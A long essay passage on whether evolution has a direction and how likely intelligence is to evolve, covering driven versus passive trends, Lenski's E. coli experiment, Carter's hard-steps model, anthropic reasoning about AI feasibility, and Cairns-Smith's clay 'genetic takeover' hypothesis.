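*Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* quotes McShea's remark that increasing complexity is "still the conventional wisdom" among biologists. Discover's *Onward and Upward?* describes his challenge to it. He and others developed three tests for telling the two kinds of trend apart:

1. **The minimum.** If selection pushes most lineages upwards, the smallest or simplest members of a group should increase too. In a passive trend they stay near the wall.
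2. **Ancestors and descendants.** In a driven trend, descendants exceed their ancestors more often than they fall short. The ancestors must not lie too close to the wall, since, as *Evolutionary Trends* explains, almost any descendant of a very simple ancestor will be more complex.
3. **Subclades.** A whole group may have many small members and a long tail of large ones under either kind of trend. The test looks at a branch that lies well away from the wall. If the branch has the same lopsided shape, the trend is probably driven, and if it is symmetrical, the trend is probably passive.

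The answer can change with scale. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates how a passive trend can be made up of driven trends that run in opposite directions. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, developed a way to split a trend into driven and passive parts, and applied it to the size of fossil rodents and the muscles of brachiopods, which are shelled sea animals.

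The evidence that body size tends to increase is mixed. John Alroy compared 1,534 species of North American fossil mammals in 1998 and found that newer species were on average about 9 per cent heavier than older ones in the same genus, though small mammals showed almost no increase. David Jablonski found in 1997 that lineages of Cretaceous molluscs shrank about as often as they grew. Horses, once the textbook case of steady growth, stayed between about 10 and 50 kilograms for 35 million years, after which some lineages grew and others shrank. Noel Heim and colleagues (2015) found that the average size of marine animals rose too much for a passive trend to explain, mostly because groups of already large animals branched faster.

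Complexity is harder to measure. McShea's 1993 comparison of mammal backbones found no general tendency for descendants to have more varied vertebrae than their ancestors. But a 2008 study by Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues found that many separate lineages of crustaceans had evolved more specialized sets of limbs, which looks like a driven trend within that group. For life as a whole, the minimum complexity has barely changed, since bacteria are still abundant. Miconi's *Evolution and Complexity* (2008) concluded that evolution does have an "arrow of complexity", but that it is best read as passive rather than driven.

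Brain size is the trait most relevant to whether evolution favors intelligence. In 2010, Stephen Montgomery and colleagues reconstructed the brthe brain sizes of ancestral primates and found that brains tended to enlarge on most branches of the family tree but shrank on some. This supports a driven trend in primates, but it does not show that the same pressures act on other organisms, such as beetles or oaks.

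Complexity can rise steadily without bringing more capability. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, explain how complexity can accumulate without being useful. Suppose a gene with two jobs is accidentally copied. One copy then loses the first job and the other copy loses the second. The organism now needs two genes to do what one did before, and it does neither job better. Repeated often enough, such steps produce elaborate machinery that selection cannot easily simplify. *Mapping life’s disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (2026) surveys the debate and finds good evidence that maximum complexity has risen, but no agreement about whether selection, accumulated accidents or both explain the rise.

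### Arms races

An arms race is the most familiar way for selection to keep pushing in one direction. Faster rabbits favour faster foxes, which favour still faster rabbits. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs set out the theory in 1979 and pointed out that the stakes may be unequal, since a rabbit that loses the chase dies while a fox that loses only misses a meal. Both may improve greatly while foxes catch rabbits about as often as before. Because each side keeps changing the other's environment, selection can keep pushing for much longer than it would in a fixed climate.

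Which traits improve depends on the contest. In western North America, some newts carry enough poison to kill several people, and the garter snakes that eat them have evolved nerve proteins that resist it. The contest has produced extreme toxicity and resistance without making either animal noticeably cleverer. The most resistant snakes also tend to crawl more slowly, and trade-offs of this kind can halt an arms race. A parasite may even do best by losing organs that its host makes unnecessary.

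An arms race rewards intelligence where an animal must predict or outwit rivals whose behaviour keeps changing. *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness* (Joshi, Tononi and Koch, 2013) suggests how a demanding task can make a more complex brain necessary. The researchers simulated the evolution of simple creatures' brains over tens of thousands of generations, rewarding creatures that crossed a maze quickly. The minimum brain complexity found among the creatures rose with their fitness. However, the researchers chose a task that requires some brain, and tasks in nature often don't. Arms races therefore make intelligence likely only in certain contests, and they normally produce descendants, such as a better rabbit or fox, rather than constructed successors.

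### The growth of cooperation

John Stewart, an Australian writer on evolution, makes a stronger claim in *Evolution's Arrow* (2000) and later work. He argues that cooperation offers large gains at every level of life, because partners can divide their labour and avoid harmful competition. The main obstacle is free riders, who benefit without contributing. Cooperation can still evolve when some part of the group gains enough power to reward cooperators and restrain free riders, and benefits from doing so. The group can then become a single larger unit, and the same process can start again among such units. Stewart sees this pattern in the origins of complex cells, many-celled bodies and human societies, and expects it to lead to a cooperative organization that covers the planet.

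Stewart's theory has a real mechanism, unlike Teilhard's, and several of the steps it describes certainly happened. But few lineages took them, and most cells still live outside many-celled bodies. Life also began with small units, so a few large ones might appear by the same kind of spread that Gould's wall produces. The theory is also more useful for predicting the size of future units than their minds, because an ant colony cooperates closely without building machines. If Stewart is right about the far future, the successor of separate human societies would be a larger whole that includes them, which is closer to absorption than to displacement.

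### The law of increasing functional information

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) make the most ambitious recent case for direction, proposing a law that covers stars, minerals and organisms. They propose that a system's functional information will increase if many configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. They count persistence itself as a function, so a mineral that resists decay passes a kind of selection.

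The biologist Jack Szostak had introduced functional information in 2003 as a measure of how rare a given level of performance is:

I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ).

Here x is a function, Eₓ is a level of performance at it, and F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform at least that well. If one RNA molecule in 1,024 binds a chosen target strongly enough, binding at that strength takes 10 bits of functional information. An RNA of ten units has 4¹⁰ possible sequences, about a million, so its functional information cannot exceed 20 bits. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) reports that Szostak measured functional information in the laboratory by repeatedly selecting and mutating RNA molecules, and that it rose as the molecules bound better.

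For a fixed function, however, the law is nearly true by definition. Fewer configurations can meet a higher standard than a lower one, so any process that raises performance also raises functional information. Wong and colleagues also define an evolving system partly by its growing diversity and pattern. It is harder to explain why new functions keep appearing. They suggest that new combinations create further possibilities, that selection favours systems that can produce new functions, and that arms races can drive competitors to higher levels of information processing, perhaps including consciousness.

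Meredith Root-Bernstein objected to the biology in a 2024 letter, *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, arguing that Wong and colleagues had ignored how common simple forms are. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) denied that the law needs any agent pulling nature towards a goal. They said that simple things can persist while the biosphere as a whole gains functional information, and that bacteria look simpler than they are because most live in cooperating communities. This defence fits the evidence better than a claim that every lineage becomes more complex, but it leaves the law compatible with a passive trend.

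The geneticist Michael Lynch was harsher in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025). He sees no evidence that selection relentlessly pursues complexity and thinks much of it accumulates where selection is weak. In small populations, luck can preserve slightly wasteful additions that selection would remove in large populations. Why Evolution Is True's *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025) quotes his example that cells with nuclei have more complicated protein-making machinery than bacteria but do not make proteins faster or more accurately. The post mostly agrees with Lynch but disputes his claim that only a small number of lineages have become more complex, since most many-celled organisms are more complex than their ancestors.

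Testing the law is difficult. The astrobiologist Sara Walker told Quanta Magazine that she saw no objective way to do it. Robert Hazen, one of the law's proposers, admits that nobody can calculate the functional information of even a single cell, but he thinks a rough idea of it is still useful. Wong and colleagues offer one possible test, on Saturn's moon Titan. They suggest that graphene, a form of carbon, might store hydrogen there and help renew the methane from which Titan's organic chemistry starts. They also suggest that NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for it. Finding such a cycle would support selection for persistence in chemistry without life, but it would be little evidence about minds.

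Others have already applied selection for function to cancer, in *A new perspective on tumor progression* (2024), and to ageing, in *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* (2025). A 2026 review, *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, lists the law among life's organizing principles and connects it with the emergence of cognition. These papers are not a substitute for testing the law. Rival explanations also remain open. For example, Lineweaver (2025) proposes in *Beyond the Second Law* that evolution tends to increase the production of entropy, or disorder, as living things find more ways to use energy.

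The law does not specify which functions selection will favour, so it is not enough to support Quanta Magazine's suggestion that complex and intelligent life should be widespread if the law is right. Wong and colleagues accept that a system may lose some functions while functional information for the selected one rises, as happened with Spiegelman's RNA. The law would make intelligence likely only if many environments favoured it and many lineages could evolve it. The biologist Ernst Mayr doubted this because humanlike intelligence has arisen only once.

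## Whether intelligence would evolve again

Mayr argued from the single case of human intelligence among the roughly 50 billion species that he estimated have lived on earth. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that if enough different routes lead to intelligence, the total chance of reaching it can be high even when each route is very unlikely (recounted in Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021, *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*). Neither man could settle the matter, because they had only one history of life to study.

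### Gould's tape of life

Stephen Jay Gould's *Wonderful Life* (1989) describes the Burgess Shale, a bed of rock in Canada that preserves soft-bodied sea animals from about 508 million years ago. Gould argued that nobody looking at those animals at the time could have picked out the lineages that would survive. He asked readers to imagine rewinding the tape of life to that moment, erasing everything that followed and letting it run again. He thought each rerun would probably leave different survivors, and "the chance becomes vanishingly small that anything like human intelligence" would appear. One of the Burgess animals, *Pikaia*, was a swimming animal a few centimetres long that Gould took to be an early relative of the vertebrates. If its kind had died out, there might have been no fish, birds or people.

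Gould called this dependence on earlier events contingency. *Wonderful Life* uses the word to describe cause, but it can also mean that something is unlikely, and *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* warns against confusing the two. An event may depend entirely on an earlier one and still be almost certain once the earlier one has happened. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* describes one way this dependence arises. Some mutations help an organism only if it already carries certain others, so the order in which mutations occur can send two lineages in different directions. If every mutation had the same effect whatever came before it, later changes would not depend on earlier ones.

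The best-known reply to Gould comes from Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who also studied the Burgess fossils. He argues that something very like a human is "an evolutionary inevitability". He relies on convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages, and his *Evolution* (2010) gives dozens of examples. Poisonous frogs evolved separately in Madagascar and South America. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the dinosaurs related to birds. A single-celled parasite of worms has come to resemble a tapeworm, with segments and attachment organs. Conway Morris infers that only a few designs work and that lineages evolve them repeatedly. He also argues that many parts of the nervous system, such as its signalling chemicals, existed long before nerves did.

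The examples make Gould's reruns look less chaotic, but they include only successes. Estimating how likely a feature is to evolve also requires counting the lineages that could have evolved it but did not. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, reviewed laboratory evidence as well as examples from fossils and living species. They found that evolution repeats itself surprisingly often among close relatives, and less often as lineages accumulate different histories. Conway Morris concedes that nobody yet knows whether the origins of life's major divisions follow the same rule as his frog examples.

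### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Bacteria breed fast enough for biologists to rerun a short stretch of evolution. In 1988 Richard Lenski, who later worked on the Avida experiment, began growing twelve populations of *E. coli*. Zimmer (2008), in *A New Step In Evolution*, explains that all twelve descend from a single microbe. Every day the researchers move one per cent of each culture into a fresh flask, where the bacteria go through six or seven generations before their food runs out. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample. The frozen cells remain alive, so the team can thaw them and restart evolution from any sample.

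The flasks contain a small amount of glucose as food and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take in when oxygen is present. Lenski's *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that the populations adapted to their flasks at similar rates, but for more than 30,000 generations none of them used the citrate. By generation 31,500, one population contained cells that could use it. That population grew much larger, and National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* reports that it split into a majority that eats both foods and a minority that specializes in glucose.

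Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations for the delay. The change might have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that worked only in cells that already had certain other mutations. Replays from early and late samples should succeed about equally often under the first explanation, while late samples should do better under the second.

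New citrate users appeared only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later, and they were rare even then. The team found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones taken from the first 15,000 generations. Some earlier mutation had therefore raised the odds. Sequencing later showed that the decisive change copied an existing gene for a citrate transporter and placed the copy beside DNA that switches genes on when oxygen is present.

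Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) noted in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that after 30 years only one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability to use citrate, and that why it took so long was still unclear. They suggested that a lineage had to keep its potential to use citrate until competition from other improvements had eased.

Critics dispute how much the result proves. Conway Morris accepts that the mutations were fortuitous but calls their contingency "genuine, but of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, as can some wild *E. coli* that carry the necessary genes on extra rings of DNA. Minnich and Hovde add in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that Lenski's strain lacks a working copy of a key gene. They argue that if he had started with another common laboratory strain, citrate users would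 probably have appeared quickly in all twelve flasks.

Both criticisms may be right, but they don't show that the outcome was inevitable. If a different starting strain would have made the outcome nearly certain, then the outcome depended on the starting strain, which is what Gould meant by contingency. Conway Morris's point does show that an ability can be rare in one lineage and common across life as a whole. Citrate use looks common because many other microbes are capable of it. Whether the same is true of intelligence depends on how intelligent other animals have become.

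### Crows, octopuses and elephants

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) collects the main examples of animal intelligence outside the apes. The further back an animal's last common ancestor with humans lived, the more of its intelligence probably evolved separately.

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognition of themselves in mirrors |
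| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, deceiving rivals about hidden food |
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |

Apes are the closest animals to humans in ability, but they provide weaker evidence of convergence than octopuses do. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with stems. However, their ancestors separated from those of humans only about six million years ago, so the two species probably inherited much of their intelligence from a common ancestor. Apes therefore show how much intelligence had evolved before the human lineage developed more. The common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system.

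A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Nobody had trained her to do this, but biologists later saw wild crows of her species bending twigs while making tools, so she may have been adapting a habit of her species rather than inventing a technique. The wild crows' behavior weakens the case that Betty had an insight, but it is still evidence that toolmaking evolved in animals only distantly related to primates.

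Brain anatomy also points to separate origins. In birds and mammals, much of complex cognition takes place in the pallium, which in mammals includes the layered neocortex. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared how matching sensory circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice. Neurons with equivalent functions formed at different times and in different brain regions, and their gene activity diverged early. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals probably evolved similar high-level circuits independently.

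In a second 2025 study, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues compared brain cells from chickens, mice and reptiles and found more shared inheritance. The animals had most types of inhibitory neuron, which damp down activity, in common, but their excitatory neurons had diverged in many parts of the pallium. The two studies suggest that birds and mammals evolved similar circuits independently, using partly shared cell types. Neither study measured intelligence, so they support convergence in brain circuits but don't show how much intelligence those circuits can produce.

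In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) sort brains into five designs by how information flows through them, from the diffuse nerve nets of jellyfish to the human brain. Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, share the fourth design, in which several looping subsystems work on the same information at once. Their common ancestor was very simple, so the design presumably evolved at least twice. Barron and colleagues place humans alone in the fifth because they think only human brains can deliberately reorganize their own flow of control.

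Traits that evolved separately may still depend on a lucky feature of a shared ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had. The worm ancestor of octopuses and humans may likewise have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that an animal's intelligence may not scale up. Chess programs beat every human at chess, but nobody could turn the same method into a general intelligence.

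### Why problem-solving is not yet technology

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, point out that nearly every ability behind human technology exists in some other species. Animals use tools, solve puzzles, follow another's gaze and teach or copy behaviour. Technology needs those abilities together in one animal, along with a body that can make things and a way to pass on inventions so that each generation can improve them. Octopuses have eight skilled arms, but most live for only a year or two, and mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, so the young have nobody to learn from. Octopuses also cannot light a fire underwater. Crows do pass on patterns of tool use, but their tools have remained simple. Dolphins have large brains but no hands with which to make tools.

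No other living lineage has combined all this. The last stretch may be improbable, or the first species to complete it may stop the rest. Humans occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user and have driven many large animals extinct, perhaps including Neanderthals. Shulman and Bostrom note that, if this is typical, most civilizations will find themselves alone on their planets even where intelligence evolves easily.

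Pre-emption cannot explain, however, why animals with complex brains lived on land for hundreds of millions of years before humans without leaving any sign of a civilization. The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver has used isolated landmasses as a rough test. Australia, South America and Madagascar spent tens of millions of years largely cut off from Africa, and none produced anything like a human. Three cases are too few to show that clever animals are extraordinarily unlikely to evolve the ability to build technology, but they count against the idea that this routinely happens within a few tens of millions of years.

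### Carter's hard steps

If human intelligence was improbable, the date of its arrival may show it. Life took about 4 billion years to produce humans, and the brightening sun will probably make the earth unfit for complex life in roughly another billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the two timescales are strangely similar, given that one depends on biology and the other on how stars burn. (He used the sun's full lifetime of about 10 billion years, of which half has passed.)

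Carter compared the sun's lifetime with the average time intelligence takes to evolve on a planet like the earth. If intelligence usually takes far less time, humans should have found themselves on a much younger planet. If it takes about the same time, the match is a coincidence. But if it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do must do so before their star makes them uninhabitable, most likely towards the end of that period. Carter therefore preferred the third possibility. He supposed that a few hard steps caused the delay, and in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) he described each as "against the odds within the allowed time".

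The number of hard steps can be estimated from the time that remains. Suppose n steps must happen in order and that step i has a small constant chance λᵢ of happening per unit of time. The chance that all of them have happened by time t is then about

λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ / n!.

Only planets where the last step happens within the habitable period T have anyone to do the calculation. On those planets, the chance that the last step happened by time t is the expression above divided by its value at T. The rates and the n! cancel, which leaves

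P(finished by t, given finished by T) = (t/T)ⁿ.

The average finishing time is nT/(n + 1), so the expected time left is

T − nT/(n + 1) = T/(n + 1).

If T is 5.5 billion years and 1 billion remain, n is about 4.5. Carter's original figures gave only one or two. Andrew Watson later estimated four, and Carter revised his own estimate to five or six. David Waltham found that as many as twelve would still be within a 95 per cent confidence interval.

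Because the rates cancel, we can infer almost nothing about how hard a hard step is from its timing. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Some of the locks take much longer than an hour on average. Among the few burglars who succeed, all the hard locks will have taken about the same time, roughly a fifth to a third of an hour, even if one of them normally takes a million years.

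The model also predicts that hard steps will be spread fairly evenly through time. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between them is 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.92 billion that the formula gives for five steps in 5.5 billion years. But people already knew the fossil record when they chose these candidates, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the model than a successful prediction would be.

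### Slow luck or late oxygen

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reversed Carter's question by fixing the number of steps and using the dates of four transitions (life, cells with nuclei, sex and intelligence) to estimate how long each would take on average. Before looking at the dates, they gave equal weight to every order of magnitude between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10¹⁹ years. This put 18 per cent of the probability on rates that give intelligence a better than 1 per cent chance of evolving during the earth's habitable lifetime. Once they added the dates, that figure fell to 0.03 per cent, and nearly 99 per cent of the probability went to rates that give a chance below one in a trillion.

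The dates had this effect because they exclude quick transitions but cannot exclude slow ones. If a step had failed, nobody would be here to record it, so an average wait of 100 billion years fits the fossils as well as one of 10¹⁹ years. The weight given to enormous waits therefore depends on the starting assumption. In a version with three transitions, the researchers found that capping each average wait at about 40 billion years would leave a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving. They consider such a cap unreasonably optimistic. Their calculation gives good support to the claim that, under Carter's assumptions, some steps were slow, but less to their suggestion that humans may be alone in the observable universe, because that relies on allowing for waits a billion times longer than the age of the earth.

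Mills and colleagues question the assumptions of Carter's model, which treats the earth as equally suitable for humans from the beginning. For most of the earth's history, people could not have breathed the air. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, they need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88 per cent. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, after roughly 91 per cent of the earth's history had passed. Humans may have appeared late because the earth could not support them earlier.

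Nor does the fact that something happened once prove it was improbable. Mills and colleagues give three other explanations:

- Earlier or parallel attempts may have died out without trace. Biologists long thought that complex cells had captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into working parts only once. Then they recognized that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done it again about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years ago, nobody would have recognized them as a second case.
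- The first success may block later ones by filling the niche, as humans may have done.
- A success may destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthesis later removed that atmosphere.

If the oxygen argument is right and humans became possible only 400 million years ago, with about a billion years remaining, the relevant window is about 1.4 billion years and Carter's formula gives n = 0.4. The timing then fits no hard steps since the window opened about as well as it fits one. This rough calculation does not cover the origin of life or of complex cells, which came much earlier. Before Mills and colleagues published, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested the same idea more fully. When they assumed that two of the transitions could not happen until oxygen had risen, fast rates became more plausible, but they still found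 a probability of over 60 per cent that intelligence had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving.

The two papers disagree less about the facts than about what needs explaining. Mills and colleagues claim only to offer a testable alternative to hard steps, not to have disproved them. Their account must also explain why oxygen took billions of years to build up, a span that again happens to be similar to the sun's lifetime. They suggest that oxygen may have been bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis existed, and that it could rise faster on other planets. If the rise instead depended on luck, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological.

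Observations of other planets could help show which steps are hard. If the origin of life is a hard step, astronomers should find few atmospheres with signs of life. If life starts easily but oxygen is hard to build up, they should find many worlds like the early earth and few with an atmosphere like today's. Disasters also make the number of hard steps uncertain. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* includes disasters that can undo earlier steps, and finds that the surviving histories may then show several hard steps close together. In that case, an estimate of their number based on the time left would be too low.

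### From evolved minds to engineered ones

The same uncertainty affects a popular argument about AI. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared thinking machines with aircraft. He argued that birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before people managed it, and that intelligent animals should give engineers the same confidence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists it as a common argument for the feasibility of human-level AI.

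Shulman and Bostrom point out that human evolution cannot by itself show that evolution produces intelligence easily. They imagine one universe in which intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and another in which it evolves on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both, every civilization finds that evolution succeeded on its own planet. If success took an absurd number of failed planets, engineers might face an equally hopeless search.

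Shulman and Bostrom's replies depend on how people should reason from their own existence, which is something philosophers disagree about. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, each person should reason as if picked at random from those who exist, so before learning anything else, they should think heads and tails equally likely. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, existing at all is also evidence for possibilities with more people, so they should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

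The self-indication assumption nearly removes the objection when applied to evolution. A universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers, so under this assumption a person's own existence is strong evidence that we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom add, however, that if intelligence were both common and quick to evolve, humans would be less likely to find themselves on an old planet in a galaxy with no sign of anyone else. The assumption therefore favours explanations in which civilizations often arise but seldom spread, perhaps because they destroy themselves or because travel between stars is impossible. It would also overturn the conclusion of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues.

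A serious drawback of self-indication is that it makes it practically certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers, whatever astronomers find, as long as one gives the idea some probability to begin with. Many philosophers are unwilling to infer so much about the universe from their own existence.

Without it, the evidence has to come from things that observers were not bound to see. Humans were bound to find that their own ancestors had evolved large brains, but not that octopuses or crows had too. The intelligence of these animals therefore counts against an extremely hard step between simple nervous systems and theirs. In slides on the same problem, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human intelligence may evolve fairly easily from that level, it may require a hard step beyond that level, or the shared ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain.

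Timing suggests that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since the split from chimpanzees. If there were about five hard steps and the arrival of humans was the last, the other four should fall at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that one of them falls within those six million years is about half a per cent. But one hard step is enough to make human intelligence unlikely to evolve again, and the model misses some kinds of failure. If most planets quickly evolve a type of nervous system that cannot lead to human intelligence and that keeps better types out, the timing would still look normal on the planets that avoid this.

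Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without destroying it. They are more doubtful about a version in which engineers rerun evolution on computers. Simulating all the nervous systems of the past billion years in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Researchers could skip much of the work, since most selection was for traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems, but nobody knows how much. Supercomputers have since become at least a hundred times faster, but this closes little of the gap.

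AI developers have taken a shorter route. They train language models on human writing, which is the product of an intelligence that had already evolved. The success of these models is better evidence about what engineers can do than the history of life is. But because the models depend on human intelligence, their success is weak evidence about how often blind evolution produces engineers.

### Rare makers can still lose their place

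If even one of the steps to human intelligence was very unlikely, most planets with life never produce a species that could build its own successor. Convergent evolution suggests that brains like those of crows and octopuses are more likely to evolve again, but it has not yet produced a second species that builds machines.

The odds that intelligence would return to earth after human extinction are a different matter, because most of the steps would not need repeating. Complex cells, animals and large brains would probably still exist. If the remaining step takes β billion years on average, the chance that it happens in the billion years left is

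1 − e^(−1/β).

If intelligence takes 300 million years to evolve on average, the chance that it evolves again within a billion years is 96 per cent. The chance falls to 17 per cent if the average is 5.5 billion years, and to 1 per cent if it is 100 billion. The available evidence is not enough to tell which average is right. If humans are the only species with this level of intelligence because they occupied the niche first, their extinction would reopen it, unless whatever removed them had filled it. A catastrophe that also killed the other large-brained animals would make the wait longer. The return of intelligence is too uncertain to rely on if humans go extinct.

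None of this rules out humans being succeeded, because they have already passed any hard steps to intelligence. In a small example from Lenski's flasks, the ability to use citrate took more than 30,000 generations to appear and has appeared in only one population of twelve, but the bacteria that had it soon outnumbered the ones they came from.

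## How a lineage can give rise to a new kind of replicator

The bacteria that came to dominate one of Lenski's flasks stored their hereditary information in DNA, like the cells they outnumbered. The argument's third premise requires a more unusual change, in which a lineage gives rise to a new kind of replicator with a different hereditary material or way of copying itself. The Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith (1931–2016) proposed in 1966 that this happened near the beginning of life, when clay produced the ancestors of DNA. He later called the process genetic takeover.

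### Clay genes

Henriques (2016), in *The idea that life began as clay crystals is 50 years old*, describes the proposal as simple and radical: life began with crystals, not with delicate organic molecules. Cairns-Smith doubted that the units of DNA and RNA, called nucleotides, could have formed in useful amounts on the early earth unless some earlier kind of evolution had produced them. He thought clay could have evolved in this way, in roughly five steps:

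1. A clay crystal grows in water by adding layers. It contains irregularities, such as an iron atom where its neighbours have magnesium, and each new layer repeats the irregularities of the one beneath. When the crystal breaks, the pieces carry the same pattern and go on growing.
2. Some patterns make a crystal grow faster or break more readily, so they leave more daughters.
3. Patterns also affect which reactions take place on the crystal's surface. Some clays begin to produce organic molecules, and a clay spreads if its molecules help it, perhaps by forming a protective coating.
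4. One kind of organic molecule becomes able to pass on its own sequence. The organism now has two sets of genes, one mineral and one organic.
5. The organic genes gradually take over the control of growth and reproduction until the clay is no longer necessary.

In *Genetic Takeover* (1982), Cairns-Smith wrote that control eventually passed "entirely to the organic genes". *Life's Crystal Code* quotes him as saying there was "no foresight here". In his account, each change spread because it helped the clay organisms of the time, so selection for better clay organisms produced the organic genes that replaced them.

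Graham Cairns-Smith compared modern cells to a stone arch, which cannot stand until its last stone is in place. Cells need proteins to copy DNA and need DNA to make proteins, so neither could easily have come first. Builders support an unfinished arch with scaffolding and then remove it, and in his theory clay played that role for early life.

A completed takeover would leave little evidence. Dawkins accepted that if DNA displaced earlier replicators, no trace of them survives in living things, in a passage of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) reproduced on the web page *A. G. Cairns-Smith*. Researchers can still ask whether crystals are capable of the heredity the theory requires.

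In *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis* (2007), Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues tested the hypothesis with potassium hydrogen phthalate, a salt that is easier to study than clay. They examined whether screw dislocations, columns where part of a crystal has slipped out of line, could store information like the holes in a punched card. They split "mother" crystals, let the pieces grow in a solution of fluorescent dye, and compared the glowing patterns.

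Henriques reports that the daughters inherited their mothers' dislocations but typically gained at least as many new ones. If each daughter kept all of its mother's dislocations and gained an equal number, only one dislocation in 32 would date from the original crystal after five generations.

The chemist Manfred Eigen had worked out in 1971 how accurate copying must be for selection to preserve a variant. If the variant reproduces σ times as fast as its competitors and a fraction Q of its copies are exact, it can persist only if

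σQ > 1.

If each unit in a chain of L units has a chance q of being copied correctly, the chance of copying the whole chain without error is Q = q^L. A chain of 100 units with a 1 per cent error rate per unit has a Q of about 0.37, so it must reproduce 2.7 times as fast as its competitors to persist. Hardly any of the phthalate crystals can have been exact copies, which would leave little for selection to preserve.

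The experiment does not rule out better heredity in clay, since the salt has nothing to do with the chemistry of the early earth. Crystals can also copy information accurately if someone designs them to. Caltech's *Researchers Demonstrate Possible Primitive Mechanism of Chemical Info Self-Replication* describes a system that copies a sequence of 1s and 0s. But its crystals are made of DNA tiles, so they cannot show that crystal heredity came before organic molecules. Schulman and Winfree note in *How crystals that sense and respond to their environments could evolve* that even with accurate copying, it is not obvious how a clay genome would have evolved more complex forms.

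Few other experiments exist, and most researchers have never accepted the hypothesis. Clay may have played a smaller part in the origin of life. In 1996 James Ferris and colleagues found that one type of clay helps nucleotides join into RNA-like chains of about fifty units, and the clay needs no heredity to do this. Cairns-Smith's theory remains more useful for explaining how a takeover could happen than as an account of how life began.

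### From RNA to DNA and protein

The evidence is better for a later change of hereditary material, from RNA to DNA. Many biologists think that early organisms used RNA both to store information and to speed up chemical reactions, and that DNA and most proteins came later. In the early 1980s the groups of Thomas Cech and Sidney Altman discovered RNA molecules that act as enzymes. In 2000 other researchers found that the part of the ribosome that links amino acids into proteins is made of RNA. Cells still make the building blocks of DNA by altering those of RNA, as one would expect if DNA came second.

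DNA stores genetic information better than RNA does. Each unit of RNA has an extra chemical group that makes the chain prone to breaking. DNA also uses thymine where RNA uses uracil, which helps repair enzymes recognise a common kind of damage that turns cytosine into uracil.

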